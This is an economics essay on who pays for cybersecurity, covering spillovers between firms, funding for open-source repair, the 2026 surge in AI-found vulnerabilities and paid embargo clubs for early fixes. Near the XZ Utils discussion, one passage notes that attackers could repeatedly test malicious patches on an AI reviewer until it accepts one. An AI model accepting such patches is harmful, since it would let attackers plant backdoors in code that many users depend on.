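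This result assumes that protection does nothing against an intruder who arrives through a neighbour. That is roughly true of AI that finds flaws in a firm's public website, but not of AI that contains intrusions. Suppose the $185,000 also bought a tool that halved the chance of a breach spreading from the neighbour. With an unprotected neighbour, the firm's expected loss would fall from $280,000 to $50,000, so the package would be worth $230,000. Each firm would then buy it whether or not it expected the other to. Containment tools are therefore easier to sell to firms with careless partners, just as the cautious islander in the last section had more reason to build a dyke when the neighbour was unreliable.

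### Diversion to weaker targets

One firm's security can also harm other firms. Suppose an attacker will break into one of two firms and do $100,000 of damage. A visible defense costs $30,000 and sends the attacker to the other firm, but it makes no difference if both firms have it. With no defenses, each firm expects to lose $50,000. Either firm can avoid that loss by buying the defense, but the other will then certainly be attacked unless it buys the defense too. Both end up paying $30,000 and still have a 50% chance of being attacked.

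Kobayashi (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of the Private and Social Costs of the Provision*, argues that uncoordinated buyers can overproduce goods such as locks and safes but tend to underproduce security information. Kobayashi groups cybersecurity with security information. But if we consider the parts of cybersecurity separately, a firm's own defenses look more like locks, and only the information it could share with others is a public good.

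*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) models contagion and diversion together. Each firm chooses its probability of resisting an infection, and an attacker sees those choices before deciding where to strike. In an example with two linked firms, each chooses a 66% chance of resisting, although 63% would be best for the pair. The firms protect themselves slightly too much, whereas free-riding would have led them to protect themselves too little.

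### Which spillover is larger?

Whether firms spend too little or too much on security depends partly on how easily attackers can pick out weak targets. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, if precise targeting is very hard, attacks are almost random, so one firm's security diverts few of them to other firms, and firms in a symmetric network spend too little. If targeting is easy, security diverts more attacks, and these firms can spend too much.

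How much a firm spends on security also depends on how much of its loss can come from breaches at other firms. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) models firms that hold copies of each other's confidential documents. In this model, firms always spend too little when attacks are random. When the attacker chooses the target, firms spend too much if they share few documents and too little if they share many, because diverting the attacker to another firm benefits a firm only if its own documents aren't held there.

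De Witte and colleagues use the 2017 WannaCry ransomware as their example of a random attack and the 2016 theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee as their example of a targeted one. WannaCry infected about 200,000 computers, including machines at Britain's National Health Service and Renault, whose operators hadn't installed an available patch. A firm that mainly fears attacks like WannaCry is likely to spend less on security than would be best for society, while one that stores its own secrets and fears targeted theft may spend more.

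Most attackers want money, which gives them a reason to choose their targets. *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium* (Baksy and Caratelli, 2026) cites a dataset in which about 89% of attacks on private American firms from 2014 to 2023 had a financial motive. In the paper's model, attackers weigh the larger payoff from a big firm against its stronger defenses. Successful attacks also lower productivity across the economy. The subsidy that maximises total output in the model would raise firms' security investment by almost 11%.

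That suggests a modest shortfall, even after allowing for diversion. The estimate comes from a model and depends on how much an attack on one firm is assumed to harm the rest, which is hard to measure. Still, 11% is far from the result in the last section, where free-riding firms supplied only a third of the best level of effort.

AI could shift the balance between diversion and contagion either way. It can help attackers scan thousands of firms for the weakest, which would increase diversion. But if AI lets criminals attack every firm at once, their capacity is no longer limited, so one firm's better defenses no longer divert attacks to others, and contagion matters more. Baksy and Caratelli don't model AI, but they estimate that doubling the efficiency with which attackers reach targets would cut output by close to 2%, mostly through spillovers, and that doubling the strength of attacks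 would cut it by 0.75%.

### What banks' spending can show

Banks are a practical test case because they have a lot to lose and are closely linked to one another. Powell (2005), in *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good*, found that financial firms were putting a lot of money, staff and planning into security and did not seem to be waiting for others to act. Powell argued that they wouldn't do this if security were purely a public good, and concluded that the government should leave security to the market.

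Banks evidently keep enough of the benefit to justify large security budgets, as expected of a private good. But high spending doesn't show that they spend the right amount. A bank with $5 million of its own expected losses might spend $1.6 million whether the harm to outsiders was nothing or $100 million. Diversion would also lead to heavy spending, so banks could even be spending too much. And some of the spending was probably not voluntary, because American banks already had to follow federal rules on safeguarding customer information in 2005.

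The Cleveland Fed's *Cybersecurity and Financial Stability* (2019) accepts that financial firms invest a lot in cybersecurity but judges that the country probably still underinvests. It attributes this to cybersecurity being a public good, since everyone benefits from the financial system as a whole. The speech also warns that cyber threats can spread widely because financial firms all depend on payment and settlement systems with few substitutes. Contagion should be strongest in those systems, which makes the Cleveland Fed's judgment more plausible than Powell's conclusion, though the speech does not estimate the shortfall.

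*Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, which takes Powell's side, calls it "a colossal error" to treat every spillover as proof of a market failure. A spillover leads a firm to spend too little only if counting the benefit to others would change how much security the firm ought to buy. If a bank's first million dollars of security already gives its customers all the protection they can get, their benefit is no reason for the bank to spend a second million. Powell adds that regulators may require more security than the losses justify, and that American rules can't fix a weakness that begins on a computer abroad.

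### Organisations that can't afford it

Evidence from banks is a poor guide to small hospitals. Baksy and Caratelli find that security specialists make up a much larger share of the workforce at large firms than at small ones. An AI tool still needs staff to install it, check its findings and make the repairs, so staffing is a reasonable indicator of which organisations can use one. Attackers also target smaller firms. In one collection of incident reports from private American organisations, those with 101 to 1,000 employees accounted for about 16% of incidents in 2010 and nearly 36% in 2022. Reporting is incomplete, so better records could explain part of that rise.

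Fixed costs explain some of the staffing gap. If monitoring requires a specialist who costs $150,000 a year, that is a small expense for a firm with $5 million of expected losses, but a clinic with $100,000 of expected losses is right not to hire one. Several clinics could share the specialist, as the companies in the first section shared an on-call team. AI could also do enough of the routine work that a clinic needs only a few hours of a specialist's time.

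Other small organisations would gain from better security but, like the hospital in the first section, can't raise the money. Borrowing is difficult because preventing a breach brings in no cash to repay a loan. A water utility may need approval from a board or regulator before it can raise bills. A school has to pay for security from a budget that other people set, and a small hospital may have no surplus.

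Free-riding doesn't explain these cases well, because one town's security doesn't protect its neighbour's pumps. Outsiders bear some of the harm when a hospital turns patients away or a town loses its water, so these organisations may also undervalue security. Making a cash-strapped utility liable for that harm would give it more reason to spend on security, but it already has good reason to and lacks the money. A grant would help more, provided it covers staff time as well as software.

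## Who pays to fix open-source code that everyone uses?

A firm that repairs its own code keeps most of the benefit. But much of the code in a modern product is open source, meaning that its authors publish it and let anyone use, copy and change it for free. When that code has a flaw, thousands of products share it, and a single fix can serve them all, so whoever pays for the fix covers the cost for everyone else who uses the code.

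For example, Anthropic's models found a flaw in ImageMagick, a free program that many websites use to resize pictures. Anthropic (2026) lists the flaw as high severity on a public dashboard. ImageMagick copied text into a reserved block of memory without checking that it would fit, so a malicious file could overwrite the memory next to that block. Protecting a website from a flaw like this takes six steps.

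| Step | What happens | Type of good |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A model reads the code and points out the missing check | Private good: computing time |
| Checking the report | Someone reproduces the problem and judges whether an attacker could use it | Private good if the finder hires an expert; otherwise it uses up the maintainers' time |
| Writing the fix | A programmer or a model adds the check and a test | Private good: labour or computing time |
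| Review | A maintainer decides whether the change works and breaks nothing else | Common-pool resource: the maintainer's attention |
| Release | The project publishes a new version | Public good: the released fix |
| Installation | Each website's operator updates its own copy | Private good, with spillovers |

People often pay to find flaws because they get something in return. A security firm that reports a serious flaw gains publicity and perhaps customers, and an AI developer shows what its model can do.

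Review is harder to pay for. Only a maintainer can accept a change into the official version, and maintainers who want to hear about flaws have to let strangers report them. The people who send those reports don't pay maintainers for the time it takes to review them.

A fix helps everyone only once it is released. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews Nisimi, a researcher who searched for fixes that maintainers had accepted but never put into a released version, and got thousands of results. An unreleased fix can do more harm than good, because attackers can read it to learn where the released version is weak. Nisimi blames the manual work of copying each fix into every supported version, which small teams tend to neglect in favour of new features.

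People delay installing fixes more out of caution than to free-ride. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a survey of 308 people who work on security, whose most common reasons for postponing a fix were the risk of breaking something (28%) and lack of time (22%).

### Cheap finding, scarce attention

AI has made finding flaws very cheap. Language models found fewer than 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Checking what they find is still expensive. In a security company's example, quoted in Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer spend half an hour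 on each finding cost $128,000.

That comes to about 9 cents to produce a finding and $36 to check it. Someone who sends an unchecked finding to an open-source project pays the 9 cents and leaves the $36 to the project. If senders had to pay both, they would send far fewer reports.

Security reports are overloading open-source maintainers, as one would expect when a common-pool resource is free to use. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70 by August 2026. If each took one working day, nine would fill less than half of one person's month, while 70 would need more than three people. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that the private security mailing list for its kernel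 (the core of the operating system) had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Duplicate reports add almost nothing, but someone has to read each one to identify it as a duplicate.

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. For years the project paid a bounty to anyone who reported a real vulnerability. This subsidised demands on its scarcest resource, the time maintainers had to review reports. The bounty made sense when finding flaws took skill and time, but chatbots made it easy to submit invented ones, and Stenberg ended it in January 2026.

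The invented reports mostly stopped, but a flood of valid ones followed, and these take longer to handle, from hours to days each. Evidently finders have enough other reasons to send reports. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). This keeps the private channel free for serious flaws and lets outsiders help with the rest, but it also shows those lesser flaws to attackers. A refundable deposit on each report would be the textbook way to ration maintainers' attention, but it might also deter a volunteer who has found something important.

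Repairs have fallen far behind discoveries in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gives selected companies and open-source projects access to Claude Mythos, a model that is especially good at finding vulnerabilities. By November 2, the ledger of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects marked 217 flaws as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a count by the security firm VulnCheck of another 4,866 flaws that had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says the numbers look like "a staggering failure".

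VulnCheck's assessment is too harsh. KIberblick points out that Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher total of 629 patched flaws, because it also counts fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. VulnCheck also compares the fixes with all 37,966 candidate flaws, most of which Anthropic hasn't yet reported to anyone. It is fairer to compare them with the 5,087 flaws it has reported, of which 12% have a patch. In May the share was only 6%, based on the 1,596 reports and 97 patches that Openwall (2026) quotes from the dashboard. But the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled in those five months, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

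Many of these flaws are probably minor. VulnCheck says that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as non-vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still pending. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The danger to users is therefore smaller than the backlog suggests, but maintainers still have to read each report to find out whether it is minor.

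People who report flaws can do more of the work of confirming and fixing them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, and its owner Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Seven Microsoft researchers spent about two days on each project confirming the flaws and working out solutions, according to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026). Microsoft also investigated the Linux kernel, and *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) reports 38 accepted fixes. KIberblick runs a much smaller search and checks every finding before reporting it.

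| Program | Flaws reported | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 680 projects | 5,087 | 12% |
| GitHub and Microsoft, six projects | 99 | 56% |
| Microsoft, Linux kernel | 59 | 64% |
| KIberblick, 15 projects | 120 | 80% |

Checking by the sender seems to help a lot, but it can't explain the whole difference. Outside firms checked 1,862 of the flaws that Anthropic reported, and Anthropic sent the rest directly, in many cases because the projects asked for unchecked findings. Even if all 629 patches were for checked flaws, only 34% of the checked flaws would have been patched. Many of Anthropic's reports are also recent, and the six projects in the pilot already had support from a GitHub fund. Even in the pilot, only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached a released version by mid-November.

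Companies that own their code have kept up better. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies employ their own code reviewers, and their customers pay for the result.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a web server. Few pieces of software have so many users depending on so few people, so if free-riding means shared code gets too little repair, PHP is a likely place to see it.

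In 2024, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that funds open-source software, paid for PHP's first outside security audit in years. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer under contract to the foundation was fixing a problem the audit had found when he or she noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory when it ran out of space. At the time, nobody knew how to turn this into an attack.

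The security team worked out several possible repairs, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites, possibly creating a new way to crash servers, or requiring changes to many add-ons that outsiders maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree. The few developers who knew that part of PHP well enough had other responsibilities, and the work stopped and restarted for months.

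In 2026 several well-funded groups looked for flaws in PHP. On August 11, a researcher at Calif, a security firm that was auditing PHP under an OpenAI program, reported a way to use the memory problem to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz sent another report on August 24. The repair then became the foundation's top priority. It took ten weeks, even with several people working on it full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock.

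The searches were useful, even though some duplicated others. The danger was theoretical in 2024, and a working attack settled the question of whether to act. But nobody had finished the repair in two years, even though two groups made the same discovery on the same day in August.

Free-riding explains only part of the delay. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the security team's lack of resources and its way of making decisions. More money would have freed some developers from other work, but they would still have had to decide which websites to break. The team has since begun moving to majority decisions. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the foundation is asking companies that run on PHP to fund its security work, which gives it a reason to stress the shortage of money.

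In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) uses the case to argue that corporations should give open-source projects both money and people. The foundation pays ten core developers to work on PHP full or part time, according to Open Source Pledge, a campaign to get companies to pay maintainers, so Quintin's description of PHP as dependent on a small number of volunteers working in their free time is out of date. The paid developers did the repair, and the foundation says it couldn't have put several people on it full time without its funding.

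Open Source Pledge also points out that a company can't just send in its own engineers during an emergency, because small changes to PHP can have effects in unexpected places and it takes a long time to learn where. In the short run, the amount of time qualified people can give is nearly fixed, however much anyone offers to pay. Funding therefore has to start years before a flaw appears, when users have the least reason to think about it.

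Releasing the fix did not protect everyone. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites a scan that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses. At least 758,000 of those ran old versions that the project no longer repairs. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators who wanted to update spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the new version. These are private problems, and a better-funded PHP Foundation could solve only some of them, for example by supporting old versions for longer.

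### What users pay and what the code is worth

In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for open-source security. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects, said the grants would help maintainers deal with the surge in AI-generated reports. Two of its security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, manage the money.

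Some of this money reached PHP before the emergency. The PHP Foundation (2026) used a grant from Alpha-Omega to set up a security team in May. The initial grant covered only six months (The PHP Foundation, *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering*, 2026), but new reports will keep coming after that. Alpha-Omega wants to bring AI security help to "hundreds of thousands of projects", but $12.5 million divided among just 100,000 of them would be $125 each.

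Other funds are also small. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which supported the six projects in the pilot, started in late 2024 with $1.25 million, enough to give 125 projects $10,000 each. The Sovereign Tech Agency is unusual because it spends German taxpayers' money on software whose users are mostly outside Germany.

AI developers give much more in computing time than in cash. Anthropic launched Glasswing with $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026). In August it promised another $35 million in credits to a fund that will pay for patching vulnerabilities as well as finding them (The Next Web, 2026). Credits cost Anthropic less than their face value. They can pay for a scan or a draft patch, but not for a maintainer's salary.

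By contrast with these sums, *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, gives a very large estimate of what open-source software is worth, based on what it would cost to replace. The economists took data on which open-source packages companies build into their products and websites, counted the lines of code, and used a standard formula to convert lines into programmers' hours. At market wages, writing the most widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If open source didn't exist and every company had to write its own version of each package it used, the cost would be $8.8 trillion. Companies would then have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now, a figure that Zorz (2026) also cites in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*.

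The larger total is about 2,100 times the smaller, which is roughly how many times companies would have to rewrite the same code if each wrote its own. But if a popular package vanished, somebody would write a replacement and sell copies to companies for much less than it would cost them to write their own. So $8.8 trillion is better read as an upper limit on what users would lose than as an estimate of it.

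It also can't show that security is underfunded. By Samuelson's condition, the right amount of repair depends on what one more repair is worth, which can't be inferred from the total value of the code. Water, for example, is extremely valuable in total, but an extra glass is worth very little to most people.

If an earlier and calmer repair to PHP had saved the operator of each of the 5.1 million addresses just $10, or a few minutes of work, the total saving would have been $51 million, four times the grants of March 2026. Yet no operator would have gone to any trouble to save $10. The addresses aren't all separate organisations, and the $10 is only a guess, but the total would exceed those grants as long as the saving was more than $2.50 per address. This suggests that more repair would be worth paying for, at least for the most widely used projects.

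### Why large users pay, but not enough

Large companies have reasons to contribute. Suppose a shared library needs more reviewers, each costing $200,000 a year, and the largest user would bear 10% of any losses from flaws in the library.

| Extra reviewer | Losses prevented for all users, per year | Largest user's share |
|---|---|---|
| First | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Second | $1.5 million | $150,000 |
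| Third | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Fourth | $150,000 | $15,000 |

The largest user gains by hiring the first reviewer. It won't hire a second, because the benefit to it would be $150,000 and the reviewer would cost $200,000. Three reviewers would be best for the users as a group, and stopping at one costs them a net $1.6 million a year.

Companies also share fixes to save themselves work. A company that repairs only its own copy of a library has to repeat the repair every time it installs a new version, unless it persuades the maintainer to accept the fix. So companies often give away the fixes they write. This helps other users, but reviewing the fixes takes up more of the maintainer's attention. Paying for the review would cost the company extra and save it little.

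The money that does arrive is spread very unevenly. Zorz compares the Linux Foundation, which took in $292 million in 2024, with the Apache Software Foundation, an umbrella for projects that depend on volunteers and sponsors, which took in $2.4 million, less than 1% as much. Obscure components get the least. Zorz notes that most open-source applications don't come with a list of their components, so a company may depend on a library without knowing it exists. Such a company has misjudged a risk rather than chosen to free-ride, and a list of components would help it more than an appeal for donations.

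Company coalitions with names like Athena, Akrites and Lightwell, and a US government program called Gold Eagle, are now trying to speed up repairs.

### Paid maintainers and automated repair

One good reason to doubt that open-source repair is badly short of funding is that companies already employ many of the people who do it. According to the Linux Foundation's reports from the 2010s, paid developers did more than 80% of the work on the Linux kernel. Many of the largest technology companies depend on Linux, and none of them waited for the others to pay. Recently, Microsoft staff found flaws in the kernel and worked to get them fixed, even though Microsoft's competitors use the same code.

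A public good can attract a lot of private money when it has several very large users, as Linux does. But Linux's private security list still became unmanageable. If a project with that much support can't keep up with AI-generated reports, smaller ones probably can't either. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, supported the March 2026 grants but warned that grants alone would not solve the problem.

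The other reason is that AI can repair code as well as search it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, teams built systems to find and fix flaws without human help. For the final round in 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in real open-source projects. The systems found 54 of them and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Google's CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, according to Zorz. Models have improved greatly since then.

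At $152 each, attempting to fix all of the roughly 4,500 unpatched flaws that Anthropic has reported would cost about $680,000, or 5% of the March grants. The $152 figure is for a contest task, and a finished repair may cost more. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, writing fixes would no longer be expensive. Donors could easily pay for it, and AI developers might do it for publicity.

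This would help less than it seems to, because writing the fix was often the easy part. Stenberg says the curl team can usually fix a vulnerability quickly after confirming it. Most of the time goes into understanding the report and deciding whether an attacker could really use the flaw. If a project receives 70 reports with patches attached, its maintainers still have to review each patch.

AI can take over some of the review as well. PHP's team already uses it to test reports and to group those with the same cause, although a person still makes every decision. It might also have helped with the repair that stalled in 2024. One objection to some of the proposed fixes was that too many add-ons would need changes, and a model could now draft and test those changes. The team could also have used it to find out how many websites each plan would break, though they would still have had to decide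 whose websites were worth breaking.

Projects have another reason to be careful about who or what approves changes. In 2024, developers discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. The person who added it had spent more than two years doing useful work on the tool and had become one of its maintainers. An AI reviewer that accepted changes without a person's approval would give attackers another way in, because they could test malicious patches on the same model until it accepted one. So people will probably keep making the final decision for some time, even if AI greatly reduces the work before it.

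The shortage may also shrink as old flaws run out. Most of the vulnerabilities AI is finding have been in the code for years, and the newer findings tend to be less serious. Stenberg expects the reports to keep increasing for now but thinks they will probably slow eventually.

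## Can early access turn a public patch into a club good?

Once a project publishes a fix, anyone can install it for free. Before then, whoever holds the fix can choose who gets it. The period when only a chosen group knows about the flaw and its fix is called the embargo. Copies cost almost nothing, so the fix is always non-rival, but during the embargo it is also excludable, which makes it a club good for those few weeks. A company can charge for a place in the group, spend the money on repairing shared code, and give the repair away when the embargo ends.

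Members pay for a head start over attackers. Akrites' *Open Letter*, which launched a Linux Foundation security program in June 2026, warns that attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its published patch and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Members who install the patch before publication are already protected from those attacks.

Open-source projects already send finished fixes early to a private mailing list for Linux distributors, which use the time to prepare and test their own packages, according to a discussion on Openwall. The distributors then pass the fixes on to all their users. In 2026, companies began selling this head start directly to the organisations that run the software.

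The club can charge only for the head start, because a company that refuses to pay still gets the fix when the embargo ends. In the first section's example, a fix costs $6,000 and is worth $4,000, $3,000 and $2,000 to three companies. If two-thirds of that $9,000 in value comes from having the fix during the embargo, the companies will together pay up to $6,000, which just covers the cost. If only half does, they will pay at most $4,500, and nobody makes the fix. A longer embargo makes membership worth more, so a seller has a reason to keep fixes private for longer than is good for everyone else.

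### Early access to models

AI developers also restrict who can use their strongest models to search for flaws. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak.

Access to a model is a club good that can get crowded. One person's use doesn't wear the model out, so any number of people could use it. But each search occupies processors that can't serve anyone else at the same time, so computing power is rival, and developers ration it through prices, credits and usage limits. Even if computing power were free, developers would have a reason to keep some people out, because criminals can use a model to find flaws just as banks can.

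The advantage lasts until a comparable model goes on general sale. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of Akrites, told the technology outlet TFiR that once a public model finds a flaw, somebody else may be able to find it within hours. A flaw that only a restricted model can find should stay secret for longer.

Restricted access also created customers for early fixes. Quincy Castro is the security chief of Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software. He told Poireault that banks had used these models to find flaws they weren't equipped to fix. The banks couldn't safely publish the flaws, and the maintainers who could fix them were already overloaded. Within about two months, companies and foundations announced at least five projects to deal with such findings.

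### Who gets the fix, and for what

Chainguard launched Athena in June 2026 with members including JPMorganChase, the bank BNY, Cisco and Cloudflare. Many members find flaws through Glasswing or Daybreak and submit them through an encrypted portal. Chainguard removes duplicates, writes fixes and builds private "hardened" versions of the software. Members get these versions for 30 days before disclosure, according to Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks*. On disclosure day, all customers of Chainguard's software library get them too.

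Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, is a commercial service with two tiers. Lightwell Network is a subscription to a library of fixed packages. Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier also notifies customers of flaws before they become public and lets them request particular repairs (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act*). When a customer reports a flaw, Red Hat judges how serious it is, writes a patch for the exact version the customer runs, checks the patch with the original project and delivers a signed package. The fix is non-rival but the engineer's time is rival, so priority review is a private good sold alongside a club good.

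Members of Akrites pay a fee in one of three tiers and each lend the program between one and ten engineers, according to Poireault (2026) in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. With about 20 founding members, that is between 20 and 200 engineers. The engineers check reports, write fixes and, instead of selling them, return them to the original project, where everyone can use them.

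This looks more like a large user voluntarily funding a public good than a club, although the higher tiers bring more benefits. Akrites also plans to publish its software for handling reports so anyone can run a similar service.

In its launch announcement for Akrites, the Linux Foundation (2026) promises to return fixes "on maintainers' terms". The foundation says Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort", fixing a package itself, only if the package is important and nobody actively maintains it. The security specialist David A. Wheeler (2026) cited the announcement to correct a critic on a security mailing list who had heard that Akrites would also take over projects that were too slow.

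The US government announced its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July. It will collect flaws in open-source software and in critical infrastructure companies' systems, and is expected to involve the Treasury, the Defense Department and the country's cybersecurity agency. The White House said Gold Eagle would use existing government resources, which suggests it will get no new money. A tax-funded clearinghouse doesn't need to exclude people who don't pay, so it would only exclude people to maintain secrecy. Experts consider the government's promises overblown but think Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first, according to Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*.

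| | Who gets early access | What it costs them | What everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athena | Vetted members, 30 days before disclosure | Sharing the flaws they find, or helping to block attacks | Fixes to the latest version, through Akrites; patch files for older versions on disclosure day |
| Lightwell Clearinghouse | Any enterprise that subscribes | A subscription | Fixes that Red Hat submits to the original project |
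| Akrites | Its response team, which includes members' engineers | A fee and one to ten engineers | The fix, once the project releases it |
| Gold Eagle | Government agencies and private partners | Federal budgets pay | Faster patching, if it works as planned |

JPMorganChase belongs to both Athena and Akrites and was one of Lightwell's first customers, while Chainguard, IBM and Red Hat helped to found Akrites. Large banks evidently think early fixes are worth something, but it is hard to tell how much they pay. According to IBM and Red Hat, Amazon's online marketplace has offered Lightwell Network through "private offers" since December 1, so customers negotiate their prices individually. That could reduce the waste caused by a single price, because the seller can charge a small firm less than a bank.

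### The $5 billion and the results so far

IBM and Red Hat describe Lightwell as a $5 billion commitment, which is 400 times the grants that AI and cloud companies gave to open-source security in March. The comparison favors Lightwell, because Red Hat's announcement doesn't say over how many years the companies will spend the money or what it covers. The announcement says more than 20,000 engineers will work on the project. That is about $250,000 per engineer, which might pay each of them for a year or two, so much of the total could be the salaries of people IBM and Red Hat already employ. The companies also expect to earn the money back from subscriptions. Even a tenth of the sum would still be 40 times the grants, which is what we would expect if exclusion makes repair easier to fund.

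Most figures on results also come from the sellers. In July, IBM (2026) reported that the Lightwell catalogue held more than 6,500 fixed package versions. In August it raised the figure to more than 8,000, including fixes for 64 previously undisclosed flaws. By October it had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries.

The August figures suggest that Lightwell at first sold mostly convenience rather than secrecy. Maintainers usually fix the newest version of their software, but a bank may run a years-old version because an update could break its systems. Someone has to adapt the fix to that older version, which programmers call backporting. A seller can keep charging for ready-made backports long after the flaw is public, because doing the work in-house costs each customer more. Lightwell could therefore survive even if embargoes stopped working.

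Athena's numbers are larger and harder to interpret. At its launch in June it had processed 20,000 findings and produced 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. Three weeks later, Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* reported more than 40,000 findings. Its website now lists 21,175 "validated zero days", meaning confirmed flaws that were previously unknown. The lower number probably leaves out duplicates and flaws already fixed in projects' newest versions. The July post also gives the share of flaws in packages more than five years old as both 7% and 11%, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

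None of these totals counts the fixes that the original projects have accepted and released, which are the ones that matter to outsiders. Chainguard says that only about 6% of one major program's findings reach the original project. It estimates that even well-run disclosure might work for at most half of the projects, because many volunteer maintainers are overworked, unreachable or no longer involved. Akrites is meant to step in as a last resort for some of the rest. In August it was still testing its system, although it had already received thousands of reports.

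### Will someone else find the flaw anyway?

Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, objects that a flaw found by a language model isn't really secret, since other people can run language models too. If so, an embargo mainly delays the fix. Corbet suspects that embargoes are a habit from the last decade that is no longer useful.

The strength of this objection depends on how quickly other people find the same flaws. If outsiders have a chance $r$ of finding a flaw on any given day, it stays secret for $T$ days with probability

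$$(1-r)^T$$

At 2% a day, a secret survives 30 days with probability 55%. At 10% a day, the probability is only 4%.

Duplicate reports give a rough idea of the real rate. Robinson estimated in August that 30% of the reports Akrites had received in its first two months were duplicates. Suppose every flaw is equally easy to find and attracts an average of $m$ reports in two months, arriving at random. The share of reports that are the first for their flaw is then

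$$\frac{1-e^{-m}}{m}$$

This equals 70% when $m$ is about 0.76, or one report per flaw every 79 days. At that rediscovery rate, about 1.3% a day, a flaw would have a 68% chance of staying secret for 30 days.

The true rate could be much higher, because Akrites has no record of what attackers find or what researchers report elsewhere. It could also be much lower, because some duplicates may come from people who ran the same tool on the same popular project, and a few obvious flaws may account for many of the duplicates.

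Some flaws are found by a second group very soon after the first. Two groups reported the same PHP flaw on the same day in August, for example, though PHP is an unusually attractive target.

One reply to Corbet is that hard flaws are less likely to be rediscovered. One commenter argued that once the easy flaws are dealt with, access to a strong model isn't enough to find real ones, because somebody who knows the project has to guide the model carefully. If so, the average rate of rediscovery is misleading. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, with a 10% daily chance of rediscovery, and half are hard, with a 0.1% chance. After 30 days, only 4% of the easy flaws would still be secret, compared with 97% of the hard ones. An embargo would therefore be nearly useless for easy flaws but work well for hard ones.

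A clearinghouse could therefore set shorter embargoes for flaws that are easier to find. If two members independently submit the same flaw, attackers can probably find it too, and the clearinghouse should release the fix quickly. Waiting is safer if nobody else reports the flaw for weeks. curl's rule goes by severity instead and makes less serious flaws public immediately, but a serious flaw can also be easy to find.

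Attackers don't always have to find a flaw from scratch. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues into working attacks, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Open-source projects do most of their work in public, so a small unexplained change to the code can be a sufficient clue. He recommends patching and releasing faster.

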